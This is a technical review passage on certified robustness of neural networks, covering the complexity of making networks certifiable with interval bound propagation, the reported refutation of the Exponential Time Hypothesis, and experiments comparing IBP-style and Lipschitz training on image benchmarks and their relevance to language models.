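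Wang and colleagues assume that coNP is not contained in NP, which means that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability. They need this assumption to show that range approximation is strictly harder than the NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. The weaker assumption that P and NP differ is enough to rule out an efficient converter.

The stronger assumption, that coNP is not contained in NP, also implies that some networks have no certifiable version that is both small and easy to check against the original, however long the search for it takes. Suppose every network did have a certifiable version of polynomial size, together with a short proof that the two match. For an unsatisfiable formula, the certifiable version of its network and the proof that it matches would together prove unsatisfiability, since running IBP on that version would give an upper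 bound below 1/2. Then coNP would be contained in NP.

### Inputs known in advance

Wang and colleagues conclude that constructing a provably robust network is hard "even if we have a robust network to start with". This is true if the certificates have to cover inputs not listed in advance. For a finite list of inputs at which the starting network is known to be robust, it is easy to convert it into a network that is provably robust at those inputs.

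To see this, let f be the first network, with its output clipped to [0, 1], and draw the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around each listed input. Balls of different classes cannot overlap, because f is robust on each of them. Build one bump per ball, equal to 1 on the ball and falling to 0 before it reaches any ball of the other class. Let P be the sum of the bumps for the upper class, clipped at 1, and let Q be the same for the lower class. The new network is

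f(x) + P(x) − Q(x).

On a ball of the upper class, IBP returns exactly 1 for P and 0 for Q, so its lower bound on the output is at least 1, however loose its bounds on f are. On a ball of the lower class, its upper bound is at most 0. IBP therefore certifies every listed input, and the network's decisions match those of f except perhaps in a thin shell around each ball. With the ReLU bumps of Wang and colleagues, the construction adds 3,138 neurons per MNIST image, or about 190 million for the 60,000 training images. The network is large, but its size grows only linearly with the number of images.

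Such a network is of little use because it gains no certificates for new images. The difficulty is that a converter has to make the network certifiable at unseen inputs, without information about where the original is robust.

### Time and size

Wang and colleagues' theorem limits how fast a converter can run, but it does not limit how small the network it produces can be. A compact certifiable network might exist but take very long to find.

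A lower bound on size needs a stronger assumption. The argument extends the formula network to include every possible clause on n variables, and gives each clause an extra input s that switches it on or off. Adding 1 − s to a clause's sum makes a switched-off clause count as satisfied. The network is large, with about 1.3 million clauses for 100 variables, but its size is still polynomial in n. Setting the switches selects a formula, and letting the n variables range between 0 and 1 gives a box. If this network had a certifiable version of polynomial size, IBP could use it to decide whether any given 3-SAT formula on n variables is satisfiable. Complexity theorists doubt that any polynomial-size circuit can do this, even one that took unlimited time to design. If they are right, some polynomial-size networks have no certifiable version of polynomial size.

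### Worst-case networks and trained ones

All these networks encode logic puzzles. The theorem shows that a converter must be slow on some networks, but a network trained on photographs may not be one of them.

Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the hard cases of complete verification do not depend on finely tuned weights and remain hard under small random changes. The proof encodes a Boolean formula as a network with one hidden layer and four ReLU neurons per clause. The network's maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. A single violated clause changes this maximum by only 1/3, which noise on thousands of weights could hide. The proof therefore uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses violated by every assignment. Telling these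 two kinds apart is also NP-hard. The gap between their maximum outputs grows with the size of the formula, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 on every weight almost never changes the correct answer. An adversary still picks the network before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Making the network narrow does not remove the difficulty either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that approximating the worst-case output to within any error below 1/4 is NP-hard even for ReLU networks of width 4 that repeatedly process their own output.

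The hardness of converting a robust network into a certifiable one does not imply that training a certifiable network from data is hard. A converter has to reproduce whatever network it receives, while a training algorithm may choose any network that fits the labelled examples, including one that IBP bounds well. The hardness of conversion also does not explain why certified training loses accuracy, because certified training does not start from a robust network and translate it.

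### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Researchers often take NP-hardness to mean also that the running time must be exponential. The usual justification was the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, the conjecture that for some c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

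The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that refute it, both found by AI models and both with proofs in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that also counts the satisfying assignments. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm takes

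2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, times a polynomial. This eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0, but it still grows faster than any polynomial. 3-SAT remains NP-hard, and whether P equals NP was still open in December, as Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) explains. The theorem of Wang and colleagues never used the hypothesis and stands as before.

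The reduction turns n variables into n inputs, so the old hypothesis implied that range approximation requires 2^(cn) steps for networks with n inputs. This exponential lower bound may still hold, but it no longer has that support. The new algorithms do not obviously speed up range approximation, because translating a general network into a formula requires extra variables for the values of its neurons. The need for extra variables also prevents OpenAI's algorithm from improving on the best methods for the travelling salesman problem.

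Some published results on verification are weakened more. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied networks with few inputs. With d inputs and a fixed number of layers, one can check every linear region in time that grows like the network's size raised to a power proportional to d. They showed that this is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, but the hypothesis is false. Their other results still hold, including one showing that if FPT ≠ W[1], the power must grow with d, though perhaps more slowly. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers several of the lost bounds for graph problems from the same assumption.

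The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and could replace it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues that the weaker hypothesis remains plausible. It is roughly that satisfiability takes more than 2^(n^c) steps for every c < 1, where n is the length of the formula. If it holds, range approximation would take nearly exponential time in the size of the network, because the reduction makes a network about as large as the formula.

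OpenAI's algorithm does not affect verifiers in use today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

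## Evidence on whether expressivity or training causes the accuracy loss

Certified networks lose much more accuracy when the perturbations are larger. Ordinary networks exceed 95% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports 78.8% standard and 63.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports 51.6% standard and 35.0% certified accuracy at 8/255.

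Both results were obtained with CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, and methods that combine IBP with adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst perturbations an attack can find. MTL-IBP, which produced the result at 2/255, averages the IBP loss with the loss on attacked images. SABR, which produced the result at 8/255, runs IBP on a small box near the attacked image instead of the whole perturbation region.

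These are still roughly the best figures. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several such methods on CNN7 with an automated search. At 2/255, they improved on earlier results by more than 1% in both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, they found only marginal progress since IBP training began. All these numbers are somewhat inflated because researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, every method did worse.

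Lipschitz networks have improved more. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a 1-Lipschitz network with 256 million parameters to 85.0% standard accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A larger network trained with additional synthetic images reached 92.7% and 81.7%.

The two norms are hard to compare, but a rough conversion is possible. The corners of an ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255 lie at an ℓ2 distance of 2√3072/255, or about 111/255, from its centre, so an ℓ2 certificate of that radius covers the whole box. The larger LipNeXt network certifies 55.8% of the test images at 108/255, so it would certify roughly 55% at the ℓ∞ radius 2/255. That is about eight points below the MTL-IBP network, but LipNeXt's standard accuracy is 14 points higher.

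Failed proofs account for little of the accuracy loss. The MTL-IBP network withstood attacks on 64.4% of the test images and has certificates for 63.2%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 1.2 points to its certified accuracy. For this network, the limits of convex relaxations affect certified accuracy almost entirely through their effect on training.

### How to tell the causes apart

Training could produce such a network for any of three reasons. The architecture may be unable to represent a better one, the optimiser may have failed to find a better one, or there may be too few training images to learn a rule that works on new images.

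Comparing certified accuracy on the training and test images helps to isolate the effect of data. If it is high on the training images but low on the test images, the network needs more or better data. If it is low on the training images, the network is underfitting, because of either its capacity or the optimiser. Enlarging the network tests capacity, although larger networks can also be easier to train. The most informative experiment keeps the architecture fixed and changes the loss or the optimiser. If certified accuracy improves, the architecture could already represent a better classifier, and the original training did not find it.

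### Tighter relaxations train worse networks

IBP gives the loosest bounds of any common relaxation, but training with it often gives the best certified networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues studied why in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021). They trained the same networks with five relaxations on four datasets. Each run minimised a worst-case loss computed from one relaxation, and they used the same relaxation to certify the network.

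Besides IBP and DeepPoly, the experiments included three relaxations of intermediate tightness. hBox handles weighted sums and stable neurons exactly and uses intervals for unstable ones. DeepZ bounds an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and DeepPoly for the output. The table gives the certified accuracy of small convolutional networks. The tightness score measures how much each relaxation can certify on an ordinary MNIST network.

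| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

The comparison between IBP and hBox provides the clearest evidence. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The IBP-trained MNIST network would therefore have a certified accuracy of at least 86.8% under hBox, but training the same architecture with hBox produced a network with only 83.7%. Jovanović and colleagues state a general theorem that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation never does worse. The theorem assumes that the optimiser maximises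 certified accuracy itself, but real training minimises a loss on the training images, so poorer generalisation could explain part of the difference.

Their explanation relies on two properties of the bounds as functions of the weights, one of which is continuity. For example, a network with a single weight w might compute ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. DeepPoly picks the lower line for the ReLU according to whether the neuron's input range extends further below zero or above it, and the choice changes at w = 0. Its lower bound on the output is w for w between 0 and 1, but jumps to 1 when w reaches 0. An optimiser reducing this bound from w = 0.5 follows the slope down towards 0, steps across, and lands where the bound is 1 and the gradient is zero, so it has no gradient to follow back.

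The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bounds become when the weights of the first layer move along a straight line. IBP's bounds are then piecewise linear. Under DeepZ and DeepPoly they are ratios of polynomials, because the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), depends on the bounds of earlier layers. The degree multiplies from layer to layer and can reach 5.4 billion in a network with five layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

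Comparing five relaxations that differ in several ways at once would be weak evidence for this explanation, so Jovanović and colleagues tried to improve one property at a time. The changes often made another property worse, and no modified relaxation beat IBP.

A separate experiment better isolates the effect of continuity. It deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU by a constant ω on both sides. In other versions, the widening varied between 0 and ω and jumped F times per unit change in the bounds. These versions are all strictly tighter than the one with constant widening, and about equally tight. With ω = 2 on MNIST, constant widening gave a certified accuracy of 73.4%, while the versions with jumps gave 78.3% for F = 1, 68.0% for F = 100, 24.9% for F = 300 and 11.3% for F = 1,000. The last figure is about what a network scores by giving the same answer for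 every digit. Frequent jumps can thus ruin training even when the bounds are tighter. With ω = 0.01, the jumps were small and made no difference.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and bad local minima cause the paradox, smoothing them out should reverse it. Balauca and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to those weights. The averaged loss is always continuous and differentiable, so in the one-weight example the jump at w = 0 becomes a slope that can lead the optimiser back. Too little noise leaves the bad minima in place, and too much also flattens the good ones.

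Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so PGPE, one of the paper's two methods, estimates the gradient of the average by changing the weights in opposite directions and comparing the losses, without backpropagation. The table shows the certified accuracy of one small network, CNN3, with ordinary gradients and with PGPE. A complete verifier certified all the networks, so the differences come from training and not from the final proof.

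| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beats IBP in every row, as the explanation predicts. But part of the reversal occurs because PGPE makes IBP worse. Each PGPE estimate uses only 128 directions, far fewer than the network has weights. Smoothed DeepPoly beats ordinary IBP training only at the two smaller radii. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, so smoothing was not the only difference.

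Their other method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at randomly changed weights and is fast enough for larger networks. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255:

| Network | Parameters | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN5 | 0.28 million | IBP | 54.9% | 45.4% |
| CNN5 | 0.28 million | DeepPoly | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| CNN5 | 0.28 million | MTL-IBP | 67.0% | 53.8% |
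| CNN5 | 0.28 million | DeepPoly, smoothed | 67.9% | 54.9% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | MTL-IBP | 70.6% | 56.4% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | DeepPoly, smoothed | 72.6% | 59.3% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 63.2% |

Capacity and training affect certified accuracy by similar amounts here. Going from CNN5 to CNN7 with MTL-IBP adds 9.4 points of certified accuracy. Replacing IBP with a better training method adds 9.5 points on CNN5 and 7.3 on CNN7, without adding parameters. CNN5-L trained with smoothed DeepPoly beats the IBP-trained CNN7, which is 14 times as large.

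Smoothing itself contributes less than two points. Plain DeepPoly training already beats IBP by almost eight points on CNN5, so the paradox does not hold for every network and radius. Most of the gain comes from replacing pure IBP training, which suggests that IBP itself reduces accuracy.

### What IBP training does to the weights

The IBP loss is low only if the interval bounds are narrow, so training favours weights for which IBP is nearly exact. Mao and colleagues measure this with propagation tightness, the width of the smallest possible output interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. A value of 1 means IBP is exact.

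For a network of two linear layers without activations, IBP's bounds are exact if and only if, for each input and output, the paths through the hidden neurons all push the output in the same direction. Otherwise the paths' effects partly cancel, which IBP ignores. If no weight is zero, a network with ten inputs and ten outputs that meets this condition can have freely chosen signs for only 19 of its 100 input-output effects. A two-layer linear network without zero weights therefore cannot compute both x + y and x − y with exact bounds.

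IBP is exact if the first layer uses zero weights to copy x and y into separate neurons and the second layer adds and subtracts them. Keeping quantities separate in this way requires more neurons, so width should help IBP-trained networks.

Before training, a random linear network with 500 hidden neurons has a tightness of about 0.056, and tightness shrinks exponentially with depth. IBP training can raise it to 0.98. The table shows what happened to a four-layer network on CIFAR-10:

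| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At the smaller radius, IBP training makes the network much tighter than it needs to be, which lowers both standard and certified accuracy. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, also found that the best certified networks at small radii had a tightness close to zero. At large radii, reducing the tightness carelessly can lower certified accuracy.

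Mao and colleagues also varied network size and measured IBP-certified accuracy on the training images, a direct measure of underfitting. As they increased the depth from 3 to 13 layers, this accuracy peaked at 7 layers and then fell. They attribute the fall to the stronger regularisation that deeper networks need for IBP to stay tight.

A 13-layer network could match the 7-layer network if its six extra layers can copy their input, since copying loses no precision under IBP. In that case, a lack of capacity cannot explain the fall in accuracy. Training did not produce this solution or one as good.

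Training accuracy, by contrast, kept rising as the network grew from half to 16 times the usual width, though by smaller and smaller amounts. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width of CNN7 at 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.9% to 56.2% with IBP and from 62.8% to 63.3% with SABR. At 8/255, it lowered certified accuracy by 0.2 points with IBP and raised it by 0.8 points with SABR.

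### Loss temperature in Lipschitz networks

Norm-constrained networks avoid loose interval bounds, but they have long had a reputation for low accuracy. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) argues that the loss function is largely responsible.

Any ordinary network has some finite Lipschitz constant L. Dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions, since the highest score remains the highest. The constraint therefore limits how fast the scores can change but does not restrict the decision boundary. In one experiment, a 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-100 images with labels assigned at random from 100 classes reached a training accuracy of 99.96%, which it could only do by memorising the images.

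But small scores interact badly with the usual loss. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the cross-entropy loss is

−log σ(y·τ·f(x)),

where σ is the sigmoid, f(x) is the score and τ is a number called the temperature, which is 1 by default. Suppose one image has the right sign and a score of 0.3, and another has the wrong sign and a score of −0.1. With τ = 1, the loss pulls on the two scores with strengths of 0.43 and 0.52. The network therefore gets almost as much credit for raising a score that is already right as for correcting a mistake. With τ = 100, practically the whole pull is on the mistake.

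An unconstrained network can enlarge its weights to get the same effect as raising the temperature τ in the loss, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. As τ approaches zero, minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time, even when the classes do not overlap.

A 1-Lipschitz network with only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after its loss was tuned. However, a high temperature in the loss removes the incentive for large margins, and accuracy rose at the expense of robustness as the temperature increased. Similarly, the random-label experiment shows that the network can fit arbitrary labels, but the certified radii around the memorised images may be tiny.

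*LiST* (2026) reports that a network trained with Lipschitz constant 1 was much less accurate than one trained with constant 32. Dividing the second network's scores by 32 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions or certified radii. The 1-Lipschitz constraint therefore allows the higher accuracy, but training at the default temperature did not achieve it.

The loss can also target a particular radius. Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·ε − M), which falls as the margin M grows and reaches zero once the margin certifies the radius ε. Enlarging the margin further doesn't reduce the loss, so training can focus on images that are not yet certified at that radius.

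### Larger Lipschitz networks and more data

A better loss does not remove every limit. Hu and colleagues write that Lipschitz models often underfit even CIFAR-100, and that making them larger soon brought little further gain. Most of these models had 32 million parameters or fewer, partly because keeping large weight matrices orthogonal during training took a lot of computation.

LipNeXt reduces the computation needed to train orthogonal layers. Its optimiser rotates each orthogonal matrix slightly at every step, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications. Instead of using convolutions, the network shifts some of its features one position sideways or up and down, which mixes neighbouring parts of the image and preserves the ℓ2 norm. Because the architecture and the optimiser changed together, a comparison with older models does not show which of them helped.

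Experiments within the LipNeXt family are easier to interpret. On 400 classes of ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 raised its standard accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and its certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, but fell to 26.8% with 128. On the full ImageNet, doubling the network from one to two billion parameters still raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4%, so capacity was probably still a limit at one billion.

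The results on CIFAR-10 follow another pattern. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii:

| Parameters | Generated images | Standard accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

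Without extra data, the larger network is more accurate but certifies fewer images at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on its training images does not carry over to new ones. When they added training images generated by a diffusion model, the same 256-million-parameter network gained 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. The network therefore already had enough capacity for these results and was limited by its training data.

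Architecture matters less once the extra images are available. Seven earlier types of Lipschitz network, with 59 to 83 million parameters, all reach between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255 when trained with these images.

### The case for each explanation

Training causes part of the accuracy loss at small radii. CNN7 certified more images when it was trained with MTL-IBP instead of IBP, so the architecture could already represent the better network. Kaulen and colleagues also raised the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP at 2/255 by nearly 6% over the best earlier results through tuning alone. They credit much of the improvement in the older methods to a gradual transition from the ordinary training loss to the certified one, a practice other researchers had abandoned.

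The case for limited capacity is stronger at 8/255. There, IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reach about the same certified accuracy on CNN7, even after careful tuning. Doubling the width changes the result by less than a point, and on the smaller CNN3, smoothed training with a tighter relaxation does worse than plain IBP. Since so many methods reach the same level, there may be no weights for this architecture that give much higher certified accuracy. The existence theorems do not contradict this, because they allow networks of any size. A network of fixed size must use some of its neurons to keep its interval bounds tight, and at this radius the successful methods make those bounds almost perfectly tight.

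But all four methods use IBP bounds in the loss, so they may fail for the same reason. A larger architecture with a different design might also succeed where a wider CNN7 does not. CNN7 has 17 million parameters, while LipNeXt has up to two billion.

Too little training data could be the limit at 8/255 as well. Generated images helped the Lipschitz networks most at the largest radius, and the same may be true of IBP-style networks. Training CNN7 at 8/255 with generated images would test this directly, especially if the experiment also compared certified accuracy on training and test images.

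The evidence against a basic limit on expressivity is stronger for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt network comes within a few points of the standard accuracy of ordinary networks and certifies most test images at radius 36/255, where the law of robustness barely constrains accuracy. Certified accuracy still drops sharply at larger radii, and the experiments do not show how much of that drop any network could avoid.

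### From small images to language models

These results apply only partly to large language models. The rescaling argument holds for any model that picks the highest score, whatever its inputs, but language models usually choose the next word at random, with probabilities computed from the scores. Dividing the scores by L makes these probabilities more equal, and multiplying by L again restores the original probabilities and the original Lipschitz constant. Béthune and colleagues accept that a Lipschitz constraint reduces expressivity when the output values themselves matter.

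The architectures differ too. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt without it. Their experiments show that Lipschitz certificates are compatible with billions of parameters, but not with a transformer. IBP-style training has been shown to work on an even narrower range of architectures. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certificates and real security, such methods could handle few types of network until very recently, and only recent work extends them to activations other than ReLU.

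Text also has no obvious counterpart to a slight change in every pixel. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) uses synonym substitution and computes certificates for sequence models such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, at context lengths of up to 1,024. The paper predicts that, for some of these models, wherever IBP loses at least ten points of certified accuracy as the context lengthens, the best tighter method will lose at least half as much. Even a perfect certificate against synonym substitution would not cover inserted or rewritten sentences, which attacks on chatbots often use.
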